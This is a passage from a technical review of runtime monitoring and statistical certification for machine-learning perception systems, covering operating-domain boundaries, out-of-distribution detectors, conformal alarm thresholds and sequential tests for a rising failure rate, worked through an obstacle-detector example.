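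Christensen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that the region shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. Given all 3,000 of the obstacle detector's encounters, the method would probably include the night, because 300 records support it, even though the detector fails the 1% limit there. Marking the six night-time misses as outside points would not help much, because it would remove only six small areas from the region, while the evidence suggests a raised failure rate throughout the night. The developer has to remove the conditions that fail the limit first and then use the method to find which combinations the remaining tests cover. Christensen and colleagues have also not yet tested the method on mislabelled records or on data that shift between development and operation.

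### Detecting unfamiliar images and text

A camera image has millions of pixel values, and no useful range can be set for any one of them, so image monitors score how much a new image differs from the training data. Dario and colleagues fit a distribution to each of four image properties, such as brightness, over the training images. Their monitor rejects an image if any property falls in the extreme tails of its distribution. Other detectors use the network's internal values, for example to measure the distance from a new image to the fifth-nearest training image.

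The developer usually sets the cut-off using familiar data, at the score that a small share of familiar inputs, say 5%, would exceed. This requires no unfamiliar examples, which helps because nobody can collect a representative sample of them. But this cut-off determines only how often the detector rejects familiar inputs. The developer still has to measure how many unfamiliar inputs and how many errors it catches.

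The runway experiment shows how loosely unfamiliarity and error can be related. These are results for the monitor that checks the four image properties:

| Test images | Network's error rate | Images rejected | Share of errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 19% | 80% |
| Light fog | 24% | 40% | 63% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 79% | 24% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 85% |

Medium fog greatly changed the images' appearance but had little effect on the network's performance, so most of the rejections were unnecessary. Frosted blur nearly doubled the error rate, but the monitor rejected no more images than usual, presumably because this blur barely changes the four properties.

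A network can also fail on familiar images. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested a standard object detector on 2,693 photographs of people from the same collection as its training data. They asked whether a monitor could distinguish the photographs in which the detector missed somebody from the rest. They measured the probability that the monitor ranks a random failure as more suspicious than a random success, which would be 50% by chance. Three monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs scored between 52.5% and 54.3%.

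Zimmermann and colleagues then trained a monitor on examples of the detector's failures, and it scored 92.9%. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and treats disagreement as a warning. With the cut-off set for 5% false alarms, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images this monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images and about 65% in those accepted by the detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Most of the gain seems to come from combining labelled failures with both sources of information, since an ordinary classifier used in place of the comparison did only 0.8 percentage points worse.

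The new monitor's advantage was smaller on unfamiliar images. Across six image sets, including cartoons, sketches, tattoos and bad weather, the person detector found on average 34.2% of the people in the images that the new monitor accepted, compared with 32.8% in those accepted by the best detector of unfamiliar inputs. The paper's conclusion gives the figure as 85% for new visual domains too, but its results contradict this. A developer who has labelled failures should probably use both kinds of monitor.

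For text, *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) also favours a combination of methods. A guard model is a language model trained on examples of known failures to classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe. The benchmark covers seven kinds of failure outside this training, including sycophancy and deception. A small guard model combined with a detector of unfamiliar inputs outperformed a guard model 20 times larger working alone. Such a detector should help most with new kinds of failure, so it would probably add less in a service whose failures are mostly of known kinds.

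### How often each condition occurs

All these monitors judge one input at a time. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, holds that detection must also cover shifts in the data as a whole. The overall failure rate is a weighted sum:

overall rate = Σ (share of encounters in condition c) × (failure rate in condition c)

Zhao and colleagues write the same thing as an integral over all possible scenarios. They describe an ODD as an operational profile without the distribution. It lists what can happen but not how often, and the overall failure rate depends on both.

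In the obstacle detector's tests, 10% of encounters were at night, and the overall observed rate was 0.9 × 0.33% + 0.1 × 2.0% = 0.5%. If the night share rises to 40%, the expected rate is 0.6 × 0.33% + 0.4 × 2.0% = 1.0%. This exceeds the certified bound of 0.77%, even though the detector has not changed.

The developer can avoid this by certifying day and night separately and combining the two joint bounds, 0.63% and 4.3%, for whatever mix occurs.

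| Night share | Expected failure rate | Bound for this mix |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 26% | 0.77% | 1.6% |
| 40% | 1.0% | 2.1% |

At the original mix, this bound is higher than the pooled 0.77% because it allows for chance error in both samples, but it stays valid when the mix changes. If the authority's 1% limit applied to the overall rate, the certificate could allow night driving in up to about 10% of encounters.

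Separate bounds also let the developer test night driving more often than it occurs. Zhao and colleagues note that testers can still estimate overall risk from deliberately chosen scenarios if they weight each result by how often its scenario occurs. If half of the 3,000 encounters were at night and the observed rates stayed the same, the night bound would fall from 4.3% to just under 3%, and the bound for a 40% night share would fall from 2.1% to about 1.6%.

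A change in the mix is much easier to notice than a change in the failure rate. If the night share rises from 10% to 40%, the number of night encounters in every 50 rises from about 5 to about 20, a change that can be detected with a clock and a counter. The expected number of misses rises only from 0.25 to 0.5, and someone would first have to discover them. The counter records only the obstacles that the vehicle detects, but this hardly distorts the share, because the vehicle detects 98% of them even at night.

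Some conditions have no equivalent of a clock. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, estimate the share of unfamiliar inputs from the alarms of an imperfect detector. If it flags a share t of all inputs, catches a share c of the unfamiliar ones and wrongly flags a share f of the familiar ones, the true share is

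(t − f) / (c − f)

If a detector catches 80% of unfamiliar inputs, wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones, and flags 24% of all inputs, the corrected share of unfamiliar inputs is (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 20%. Weighting the network's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data by their shares gives a running estimate of overall accuracy without labeling the new inputs.

On five image datasets, the estimates were typically within 1 to 10 percentage points of the true accuracy. They were much closer than the original test accuracy when shifts were frequent, but usually no closer when shifts were rare. An error of one point is twice the obstacle detector's failure rate, so the method suits networks that fail often. Weak detectors also make the estimates less reliable, because the formula divides by c − f. For the best detector on one dataset, this difference was only about 0.2, which magnifies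 any error in the alarm count about fivefold.

The method also assumes that the network performs equally badly on all unfamiliar data. This assumption failed in a test of a network that outlines growths in images of the bowel. The network succeeded on 87% of familiar images, but on three unfamiliar collections it succeeded on 74%, 71% and 33%.

When the mix changes, the operator also needs to know how much of the old evidence still counts. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that has driven through the winter without failure and now faces summer in the same city. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of the total in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. The assessor then uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much confidence the evidence justifies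 in a failure rate below one in 1,000 scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without failure, the justified confidence in this claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%.

Those 1,000 winter scenarios provide only about as much evidence for summer driving as 120 summer scenarios would, and further winter driving adds less and less. The 90% is also a judgment, since the counts of difficult scenarios support the belief that summer is no worse but don't establish how strong that belief should be. The argument works only for a move to easier conditions. For the vehicle that switches to evening deliveries, the belief that the new mix is no worse would be false, so the operator has to reweight the separate day and night results instead.

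### How wide to draw the boundary

A narrow boundary lets the developer leave out difficult conditions and concentrate tests on the rest, so the certified bound can be lower. However, the vehicle reaches the boundary more often and has to stop or hand over. For the obstacle detector, a daylight-only certificate has a bound of 0.58%, but it excludes a tenth of the encounters at the original mix and four-tenths after the switch to evening work. The 0.58% also does not include the risks of stopping at the roadside at dusk. The continuous score of Christensen and colleagues could reduce sudden stops, because it falls gradually as conditions move away from the data and can trigger a warning before the vehicle reaches the limit.

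A tighter boundary reduces the failure rate only if the system fails more often outside it. On the ordinary runway images, the monitor that checks the aircraft's position and attitude rejected 23% of the network's errors and 20% of its correct results, which is barely better than rejecting images at random. With all three of Dario and colleagues' monitors running, the system rejected 41% of images, but the error rate among those it accepted fell only from 20% to 18%. The position limits describe the approach the aircraft is meant to fly, and there is little reason to expect the network's errors to cluster outside them. Darkness is a better basis for a boundary because the obstacle detector's observed failure rate is six times as high at night.

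The developer should fix the boundary before running the tests that support the bound. If the developer draws the boundary to exclude most of the 15 misses after seeing where they occurred, the bound from the remaining encounters will look excellent but be invalid. Certifying the best of several versions on one test set is invalid for the same reason. A boundary based on the first set of tests needs a second set to confirm it.

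More testing alone is unlikely to show that the miss rate at night is within a 1% limit, because the observed rate is already 2.0%. The developer could improve the detector, or lower the permitted speed at night and test again at that speed. The authority could instead apply the limit to the overall miss rate and cap the share of night driving, but the detector would still be about six times as likely to miss a pedestrian at night as during the day.

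## Setting the alarm threshold from calibration data

A monitor for the obstacle detector scores each encounter, and a higher score means more reason to suspect that the detector has failed. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more of the detector's failures but also raises alarms on more of its correct results.

### Trading misses against false alarms

A developer can set the threshold to balance missed detections against false ones, or to give priority to avoiding one of them. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, tried both on a simulated car, with a monitor that recognised from images when the car had reached a goal. With a balanced threshold, the monitor recognised 83% of these moments, and 87% of its detections were correct. With a threshold chosen to avoid misses, it recognised 93%, but 79%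 of its detections were correct.

When failures are rare, even a low false-alarm rate means that most alarms are false. If the detector fails in a share p of encounters, and the monitor has a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

p(1 − m) / [ p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f ]

Suppose the monitor has a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 10,000 encounters at the original mix of day and night, the detector fails about 50 times, and the monitor catches 40 of them. It also raises about 500 false alarms in the other 9,950 encounters, so only 7% of its alarms are real. At night, when the detector fails more often, 25% of the alarms are real. For half of the alarms to be real at the original mix, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.4%.

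The share would probably be even lower on the road. All 3,000 test encounters involve an obstacle, but a vehicle spends most of its time on clear road, where every alarm is false.

Experimental robots often fail at half of their tasks. If the same monitor ran on such a robot, 94% of its alarms would be real, so a good result there is weak evidence that the monitor would work well on a system that fails once in 200 encounters.

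### Deriving the conformal threshold

Conformal prediction lets the developer choose the highest acceptable miss rate and then find an alarm threshold that meets it. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies it to systems that warn drivers of danger and robots of a failing grasp. The calibration set consists of n held-out failures.

1. Compute the monitor's score for each calibration failure and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
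2. Choose ε, the highest acceptable miss rate.
3. Multiply ε by n + 1 and take the whole part of the result, k.
4. Raise an alarm whenever a new score is at or above the k-th smallest calibration score.

The guarantee comes from counting places in a ranking. Rank the score of the next failure together with the n old ones. If the order of old and new cases carries no information, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. The monitor misses the new failure only if its score is below the k-th smallest old score, which means that it takes one of the lowest k places. The probability of a miss is therefore

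k / (n + 1) ≤ ε

Ties can only reduce this probability, because a score equal to the threshold also raises an alarm. If k is 0, only a monitor that always raises an alarm can meet the target.

The assumption about order is called exchangeability, and it is weaker than independence. Luo and colleagues point out that moments from one drive may resemble each other, but each is still exchangeable with calibration moments from other drives. The assumption fails if the new failures come from different conditions or from a changed detector. It can also fail if the calibration set contains only failures that somebody noticed, because these may be easier for a monitor to catch.

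The derivation does not assume that the monitor's scores are informative, so the bound on the miss rate holds even for a poor monitor. When Luo and colleagues made their scores less informative, the false-alarm rate rose but the miss rate did not. If the scores were pure noise, a threshold that misses 6% of failures would also raise an alarm in 94% of the encounters that the detector handled correctly. A guaranteed miss rate is therefore of little use without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

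### What 15 failures can support

The obstacle detector's tests produced 15 failures. With n = 15, k reaches 1 only if ε is at least 1/16, so the lowest miss rate the developer can guarantee is 6.25%. For that guarantee, the threshold is the lowest of the 15 scores. A 5% guarantee requires 19 failures, and a 1% guarantee requires 99, which would take about 20,000 test encounters at the detector's failure rate of 0.5%.

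The 6.25% is also only an average. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) explains that the guarantee applies across all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. A threshold set from any one of them has its own miss rate, which may be higher or lower. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the distribution of these rates, which for misses is a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k.

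For a threshold at the lowest score, this distribution has a simple form. The true miss rate exceeds x only if none of the n calibration failures came from the lowest-scoring share x of all failures, and the probability of that is (1 − x)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

x = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 18%

All 15 calibration failures raise an alarm at this threshold, so the formula is the same as for a clean run of 15 trials. There is a 38% chance that the true miss rate is above 6.25%.

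The developer can choose a higher threshold to reduce false alarms. The false-alarm rates in the table below are invented, but a developer could measure them quite precisely on the 2,985 encounters that the detector handled correctly. The last column uses the average miss rate.

| Threshold | Average miss rate | 95% bound on miss rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
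| Lowest of the 15 scores | 6.25% | 18% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Second lowest | 12.5% | 28% | 12% | 3.5% |
| Third lowest | 18.75% | 36% | 8% | 4.9% |

The first row depends on a single encounter. One failure with an unusually low score can lower the threshold enough to more than double the false alarms.

The choice between the average and the bound depends on who relies on the monitor. Luo and colleagues argue that the average can reassure an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one dangerous situation. It is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, because the warning system's failures may be correlated. Luo and colleagues found little correlation in two real driving datasets. But a fleet also shares one threshold, so if an unlucky calibration set made it too high, every vehicle has the same weakness. A certificate for the fleet should therefore probably give the 18% bound.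 To lower it to 6.25%, the developer would need 47 failures, or about 9,400 encounters.

Improving the detector makes the monitor harder to calibrate, because there are fewer failures to calibrate it on. If the developer halves the failure rate, the same 3,000 encounters yield seven or eight failures, and the lowest miss rate the developer can guarantee rises to between 11% and 12.5%. A detector with no recorded failures would have a very low failure-rate bound, but the developer would have no failures for calibrating its monitor.

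Training a monitor on failures, as Zimmermann and colleagues did, can also leave less data for calibration. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) had 25 unsafe trajectories. A standard classifier used 15 of them for training and left 10 for calibration, so the lowest miss rate it could guarantee was 1/11, or 9.1%. The paper's method compares each new case with the nearest safe and unsafe examples. It can use all 25 trajectories for both training and calibration, which lowers the limit to 1/26, or 3.8%. In a test with a simulated quadcopter, using both kinds of example also gave fewer false alarms than using either kind alone, at the same guaranteed miss rate.

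### Calibrating on failures or on successes

Simulation can supply failures that would be too rare or dangerous to collect. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) built a monitor for test pilots, who need time to abort a manoeuvre and fly aircraft whose exact behaviour is still uncertain. The researchers simulated one manoeuvre, full rudder to one side and then the other, with randomly chosen aircraft parameters until they had 50 trajectories in which sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g.

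The monitor uses the three latest readings to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead. Its score compares the distance from this state to the nearest unsafe example with the distance to the nearest safe one. A low score means danger, so the ranking is the reverse of the one above, but the same argument applies. An alarm counts only if it comes at least a quarter of a second before the aircraft reaches the limit.

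Feldman and colleagues repeated the procedure with 10 datasets and tested it on 500 trajectories. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. Because this is an average over datasets, it supports the average guarantee but not a bound for any one threshold. With 50 failures, the lowest average miss rate the method can guarantee is 2.0%, while the 95% bound for a particular threshold is 5.8%.

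The guarantee does not cover false alarms. The monitor did better on false alarms than most of the alternatives, but not better than a simpler score that used the predicted sideways acceleration directly. That score is available only when the safety limit can be written as a formula. The guarantee applies to simulated flights, and it carries over to a real aircraft only if the simulator is accurate and the aircraft's parameters are like a random draw from the simulated range. The study included no real flights to check this.

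Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, calibrated on successes instead. They monitored robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their monitor reads the model's internal values and produces a score at every step. The threshold varies over the course of a run:

1. Take 30% of the successful calibration runs and compute the average score, and its usual spread, at each step.
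2. For each of the remaining runs, find the largest rise above that average, measured in units of the spread.
3. Choose a multiple of the spread that covers a share 1 − α of these largest rises.
4. At each step, set the threshold at the average plus that multiple of the spread.

If new successful runs are exchangeable with the old ones, at most a fraction α of them will raise an alarm at any point during the run. The calibration does not limit the number of failed runs that raise no alarm.

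Park and colleagues set α at 15%, 20% and 25% and averaged the results. These targets are loose, but much stricter ones are hard to guarantee with small calibration sets. For familiar tasks on a real robot arm, the calibration data came from only 12 runs. At most eight of these were available for the second step, and the lowest false-alarm rate that eight successful runs can guarantee is 1/9, or about 11%.

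The reported balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm. In simulation, it was 85% to 89% on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, it was 83% and 89% for two of the robot models but 71% for a third. If the monitor for that third model had a false-alarm rate of 20%, the average target, it missed about 37% of the failures. On the real arm, balanced accuracy was 91% to 97%.

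These figures include alarms raised at any point in a failed run, even after the robot has dropped the object. Park and colleagues therefore measured timing separately in two simulated settings. Their alarms came on average 2% to 8% of the run's length before the failure began. In one of the same tests, an earlier monitor's alarms came 27% of a run too late, when a warning may no longer be of much use.

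Other robot monitors show how much ranking details matter when there are few runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs per task and a false-alarm target of 5%, so its threshold is the highest score in any of the 19 runs. The obstacle monitor's threshold is similarly an extreme score, but the lowest from 15 failures. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) ranks the n calibration scores without the correction to n + 1, so it treats its error level as approximate. With 15 successes and a 10% target, leaving out the correction can mean choosing the 14th score instead of the 15th, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 12.5%.

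A developer with enough calibration data from both successful and failed runs can limit both false alarms and missed failures. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, test a range of thresholds and keep only those for which the calibration data support both limits with high probability. This guarantee is stronger than the usual conformal one because it applies to the threshold actually chosen. A failure counts as caught only if the alarm comes no later than the failure itself. They also derive a lower bound on the share of alarms that are real.

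Both limits held in every run where the method found an acceptable threshold, compared with 57% to 71% of runs for earlier monitors. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of such runs, compared with at most 21% for the earlier monitors. A high-probability guarantee therefore failed in at least 14% of runs once the tasks changed. The method also cannot make up for a lack of data. With 15 failures in the calibration data, no threshold that depends on them can have a 95% bound on its miss rate below 18%.

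### One decision or a whole journey

A monitor that checks ten images a second makes 6,000 decisions in a ten-minute journey. If its false-alarm rate is 1% per decision, it raises about 60 false alarms. These may come in bursts, because successive images are similar, but the vehicle is still unusable even though the monitor meets its specification.

To limit false alarms per journey, the developer can rank successful calibration journeys by their highest score. Each journey then counts as one case, however many images it contains. The robot monitors use versions of this approach.

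Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, measured how much the stronger guarantee costs. Their monitor estimates from images how comfortably a vehicle satisfies a safety rule, such as keeping clear of whatever is in front. It subtracts an allowance for its own error and certifies the moment as safe if the result is still positive. They calibrated the allowance at 90% confidence in two ways, to cover the error at one random moment in an episode or at every moment in it. These are the results for one of their monitors and a rule about clearance in front:

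| Data | Guarantee covers | Allowance for error | Moments certified safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pedestrian crossing | One random moment | 0.33 | 98.9% |
| Simulated pedestrian crossing | Whole episode | 5.78 | 54.2% |
| Real driving, recorded by Waymo | One random moment | 0.81 | 98.1% |
| Real driving, recorded by Waymo | Whole episode | 5.96 | 70.7% |

The vehicles almost always satisfied the rule, so withholding a certificate was almost always unnecessary. More data would probably not have helped much, since each calibration set already contained at least 1,000 episodes. The allowance is large because it has to cover the worst error in an episode, and a single bad estimate can make that error large. The Waymo episodes last only 8.8 seconds, so a guarantee for a whole journey would presumably require a larger allowance, and one journey in ten could still contain an error that exceeds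 it.

The unit also affects the miss rate, but in the opposite direction, because a longer failed episode gives the monitor more chances to be credited with a catch. A certificate that gives a miss rate should therefore specify the unit and how early an alarm must come to count. For the obstacle detector, the natural unit is the encounter, and the alarm must come early enough to brake.

### When new failures differ from the calibration failures

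The switch to evening deliveries breaks exchangeability. Six of the 15 calibration failures, or 40%, happened at night. The detector fails six times as often at night as during the day, so once half of all encounters are after dark, about 86% of failures will be at night. If the chosen threshold misses 2% of daytime failures and 12.5% of nighttime failures, its overall miss rate rises from 6.2% to 11% after the switch, although neither the detector nor the monitor has changed.

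The developer could calibrate separate thresholds for day and night. But with only six night-time failures, the lowest upper limit they could guarantee on the night-time miss rate is 1/7, or about 14%, and with nine daytime failures the lowest for daytime is 10%. Two other approaches keep a single threshold and weaken the exchangeability assumption.

Robust conformal prediction allows for a limited shift. The simplest form assumes that no event's probability changes by more than, say, 3 percentage points. Calibrating for an error rate of 7% then guarantees an error rate of at most 10% after the shift. The guarantee applies to each prediction, as in the standard method, but the developer has to know a limit on the shift in advance. The limit must also be smaller than the target error rate, and a larger limit requires more calibration data.

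Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shift and corrects itself from experience. After each prediction, it compares the result with what happened and adjusts the error level that it uses to set the next threshold:

new level = old level + γ × (target − error)

Here the error is 1 if the prediction missed by more than the current margin and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, an error lowers the level by 0.0045, which widens the margin and makes the monitor more conservative. A prediction within the margin raises the level by 0.0005. The adjustment from one error therefore offsets those from nine predictions within the margin, which pushes the long-run error rate towards 10%.

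The guarantee covers only the average error rate over time. With these settings, that average over T steps is at most 10% plus 21/T. This bound is 20.5% after 200 steps and 11% after 2,100. Errors can also cluster, most likely just after conditions have changed.

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods, using the settings above, on two simulated vehicles: a small car that steered through corridors with a laser scanner, and a racing car among other vehicles. The monitor predicted each car's path five steps ahead and raised an alarm if the car might come too close to an obstacle, allowing for prediction error. The researchers then made conditions harder than those in the calibration data by adding noise to the scanner, removing five of its 21 rays or putting more cars on the track.

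In each cell, the first figure is the share of violations the monitor missed, and the second is the share of alarms that were real.

| Method | Noisy scanner | Five rays missing | Five other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for error | 21% / 97% | 52% / 100% | 18% / 71% |
| Standard conformal | 10% / 79% | 44% / 85% | 10% / 67% |
| Robust conformal | 37% / 87% | 55% / 87% | 23% / 71% |
| Adaptive conformal | 4% / 61% | 44% / 92% | 3% / 54% |
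| Adaptive, with retraining | 2% / 79% | 6% / 76% | 2% / 59% |

Robust conformal prediction missed more violations than the standard method in all three tests, though the results varied a lot between trials. This is surprising, because allowing for a shift should make a monitor more cautious. The robust method's guarantee did not apply in any of the tests. Lin and colleagues had allowed for shifts of 8 percentage points for the small car and 3 for the racing car, but they estimated that the real shifts were larger in every setting. The estimated shifts also exceeded the 10% target error rate, so no permissible limit would have been large enough.

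The adaptive method did much better with the noisy scanner and the extra cars, but it raised more false alarms. With five rays missing, it still missed 44% of violations, although its measured error rate stayed within the theoretical limits. This kind of adaptive guarantee doesn't bound the miss rate, because it covers prediction errors at all steps, and most steps are uneventful. A monitor that is right at 90% of steps can still be wrong at many of the few that come before a collision.

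Lin and colleagues closed most of that gap by training additional path predictors on the cases with large prediction errors and having the monitor use the predictor that best fitted the current conditions. With five rays missing, this cut misses from 44% to 6%. But retraining also changes the monitor, so the operator would need approval for the new version or for the retraining procedure itself.

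Adaptive methods also require the outcome of each prediction. In the simulations, the monitor had error-free information about the car and every obstacle, so it could check each prediction five steps later. The obstacle detector's operator lacks this information and may never learn of a missed obstacle. If the operator counts every case without a reported problem as correct, the adaptive rule will keep making the monitor less cautious while the failures go unrecorded. Outcomes are also missing after alarms, because once the vehicle has stopped, nobody can tell whether it would have hit anything.

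## Testing in operation whether the failure rate still holds

The obstacle detector is certified for a failure rate of at most 0.77%, a bound calculated from 15 misses in 3,000 test encounters. Once the vehicle is in service, the operator can check this bound against new encounters if someone identifies the obstacles the detector missed. We first assume that a reviewer correctly labels every encounter as a detection or a miss.

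### Why a daily significance test fails

The operator might test each day's encounters separately, at a significance level of 1%. If the failure rate is exactly 0.77%, each test has about a 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in n days is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% after 100 days and 97% after a year.

If each test pools all the data since deployment, successive tests share most of their data, so false alarms build up more slowly, but one is still certain eventually. The gap between the observed and true failure rates, measured in standard errors, fluctuates as results come in and, by the law of the iterated logarithm, will eventually exceed any fixed cut-off. An operator who tests every day and acts on the first significant result is picking a day when chance has pushed the observed rate unusually high.

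A common way to monitor AI judges, which are language models that grade another model's answers, is to repeat a standard significance test at the 5% level on a rolling window at every new result. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), this method raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) simulated 36 months of ordinary 95% confidence intervals for a credit model. The final month's interval contained the true value in about 95% of runs, but all 36 intervals did so in only 14% to 18% of runs.

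### An e-process for missed obstacles

An e-process replaces the repeated tests with a single running product. Let p₀ be the certified bound, 0.77%, and let p₁ be a higher failure rate that the operator wants to detect, say 2%. The product starts at 1. After each encounter, the operator multiplies it by the probability of the result at p₁ divided by its probability at p₀:

missed obstacle: p₁ / p₀ = 2.60

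detected obstacle: (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) = 0.988

A miss multiplies the evidence against the certificate by 2.6. Each detection reduces it by 1.2%, so about 77 detections cancel out one miss.

If the true failure rate is p, the expected factor for the next encounter is

p · p₁/p₀ + (1 − p) · (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)

When p equals p₀, this comes to p₁ + (1 − p₁) = 1. When p is lower, it is below 1, because the larger factor gets less weight. The product therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the certificate. While the certificate holds, the odds are fair at best, and the gambler cannot expect to gain by choosing when to stop.

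Ville's inequality turns this into a limit on false alarms. Suppose the operator raises an alarm and stops the first time the product reaches 1/α. The product is never negative, and while the certificate holds, its expected value on stopping is at most 1. If it reached 1/α with a probability greater than α, that expected value would be greater than α × 1/α = 1, a contradiction. So while the certificate holds, the probability that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long or often the operator checks. With α = 1%, the alarm goes off when the product reaches 100. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a valid monitor as one whose probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α.

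The guarantee holds only if the chance of a miss at each encounter, given everything that has happened so far, is at most 0.77%. If the vehicle passes the same badly lit pedestrian five times and the operator counts five encounters, this one difficult case can trigger the alarm, because five misses in a row raise the product from 1 to 118.

The 0.77% bound also had a 5% chance of being too low from the start. If nothing has changed since the tests, the chance of an alarm is therefore at most 6%, and 5 percentage points of that limit allow for this possibility.

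The operator can also run the calculation for every candidate value of p₀, each with its own higher p₁, and discard the candidates whose products reach 1/α. The lowest remaining candidate is a lower bound on the true failure rate. The successive bounds form a confidence sequence, and with probability 1 − α all of them hold at once. An ordinary confidence bound holds only for a sample size that the tester fixed in advance.

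### How long detection takes

If the failure rate rises to p₁, the logarithm of the product grows at each encounter by an average of

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

This quantity, D, is the relative entropy between the two rates. The alarm goes off when the logarithm reaches ln(1/α), which takes about ln(1/α)/D encounters. If the failure rate rises to 2%, D is 0.00687. With α = 0.01, the threshold is ln(100) = 4.61, so detection takes about 670 encounters.

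| New failure rate | Encounters before the alarm | Misses by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 14,600 | 146 |
| 1.17% (half the encounters at night) | 5,200 | 60 |
| 2.0% | 670 | 13 |
| 5.0% | 90 | 4 |

The vehicle has 160 encounters a day, at 20 an hour for eight hours. Detecting a rise to 2% would take about four days, and detecting a rise to 1% would take about three months. Small rises take disproportionately long to detect because D grows roughly with the square of the rise. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds a longer expected delay for less harmful shifts.

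Each figure assumes that the operator chose p₁ correctly. With p₁ set at 2%, the product tends to grow only if the true rate is above 1.29%, so a rise to 1% would probably never raise the alarm. To detect either rise, the operator can average two products, one with p₁ at 1% and one with p₁ at 2%. The average also starts at 1 and cannot be expected to grow while the certificate holds, so the threshold stays at 100. The delays increase slightly, to about 770 encounters if the rate rises to 2% and about 16,750 if it rises to 1%.

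By the same formula, a rise in the share of night encounters from 10% to 40% takes 14,600 labelled encounters to detect from the misses, but only about 15 unlabelled encounters to detect from the share itself. The figure of 15 assumes that encounters are independent, but night encounters come in runs. Each one multiplies the product by 4, so four in a row would raise the alarm on any ordinary evening. The operator should therefore compare whole weeks, which is still much faster than waiting three months. The operator still needs to count misses to detect the effects of causes that nobody thought to monitor, such as an ageing camera.

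Separate e-processes for day and night can also speed up detection. Suppose a dirty lens raises the night failure rate from 2% to 8% and has no effect by day. The overall rate rises to 1.1%, and a pooled test would take about 7,300 encounters to detect the increase. A separate test against the night bound of 4.3% needs about 400 night encounters, or about 4,000 encounters in all, even with the threshold raised to 200 to allow for the second test. Li found a larger difference when answers got slightly worse on only one topic. A pooled e-process never detected the decline at any of three labelling rates, while separate e-processes for each topic could.

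### Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) proposed a rule that works for any loss with a fixed range, whether it is a score or a hit or miss. They call the expected loss the risk.

1. Compute an upper bound U on the risk from the test data, allowing a probability δ₁ that it is too low.
2. Choose a tolerance ε, the increase in risk that the operator will accept.
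3. As labels arrive, singly or in batches, update a lower bound L on the average risk in operation so far. Take it from a confidence sequence with a total error probability of δ₂.
4. Raise an alarm as soon as L > U + ε.

A false alarm requires at least one of the two bounds to be wrong, so its probability is at most δ₁ + δ₂. For the obstacle detector, with U = 0.77% and a tolerance of 0.23 percentage points, the alarm would go off once the lower bound passed 1.0%.

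The rule ignores changes in the data that do not raise the risk. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's illustrations, one class falls from 70% of inputs to 30%, but a model that separated the classes well still does after the change.

Podkopaev and Ramdas do not require the new conditions to be stable, because the rule tracks the average risk since deployment. But a long good record can hide a recent rise in the failure rate. Suppose the obstacle detector fails in 0.5% of its first 10,000 encounters and in 2% after that. The average stays below 0.77% until about 2,200 encounters after the change, so even a perfect test of the average would not raise an alarm before then.

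The likelihood-ratio product has a similar weakness. During 1,000 encounters at a failure rate of 0.5%, it typically falls to about 0.0005. A rise in the failure rate to 2% then takes about 1,800 encounters to detect instead of 670.

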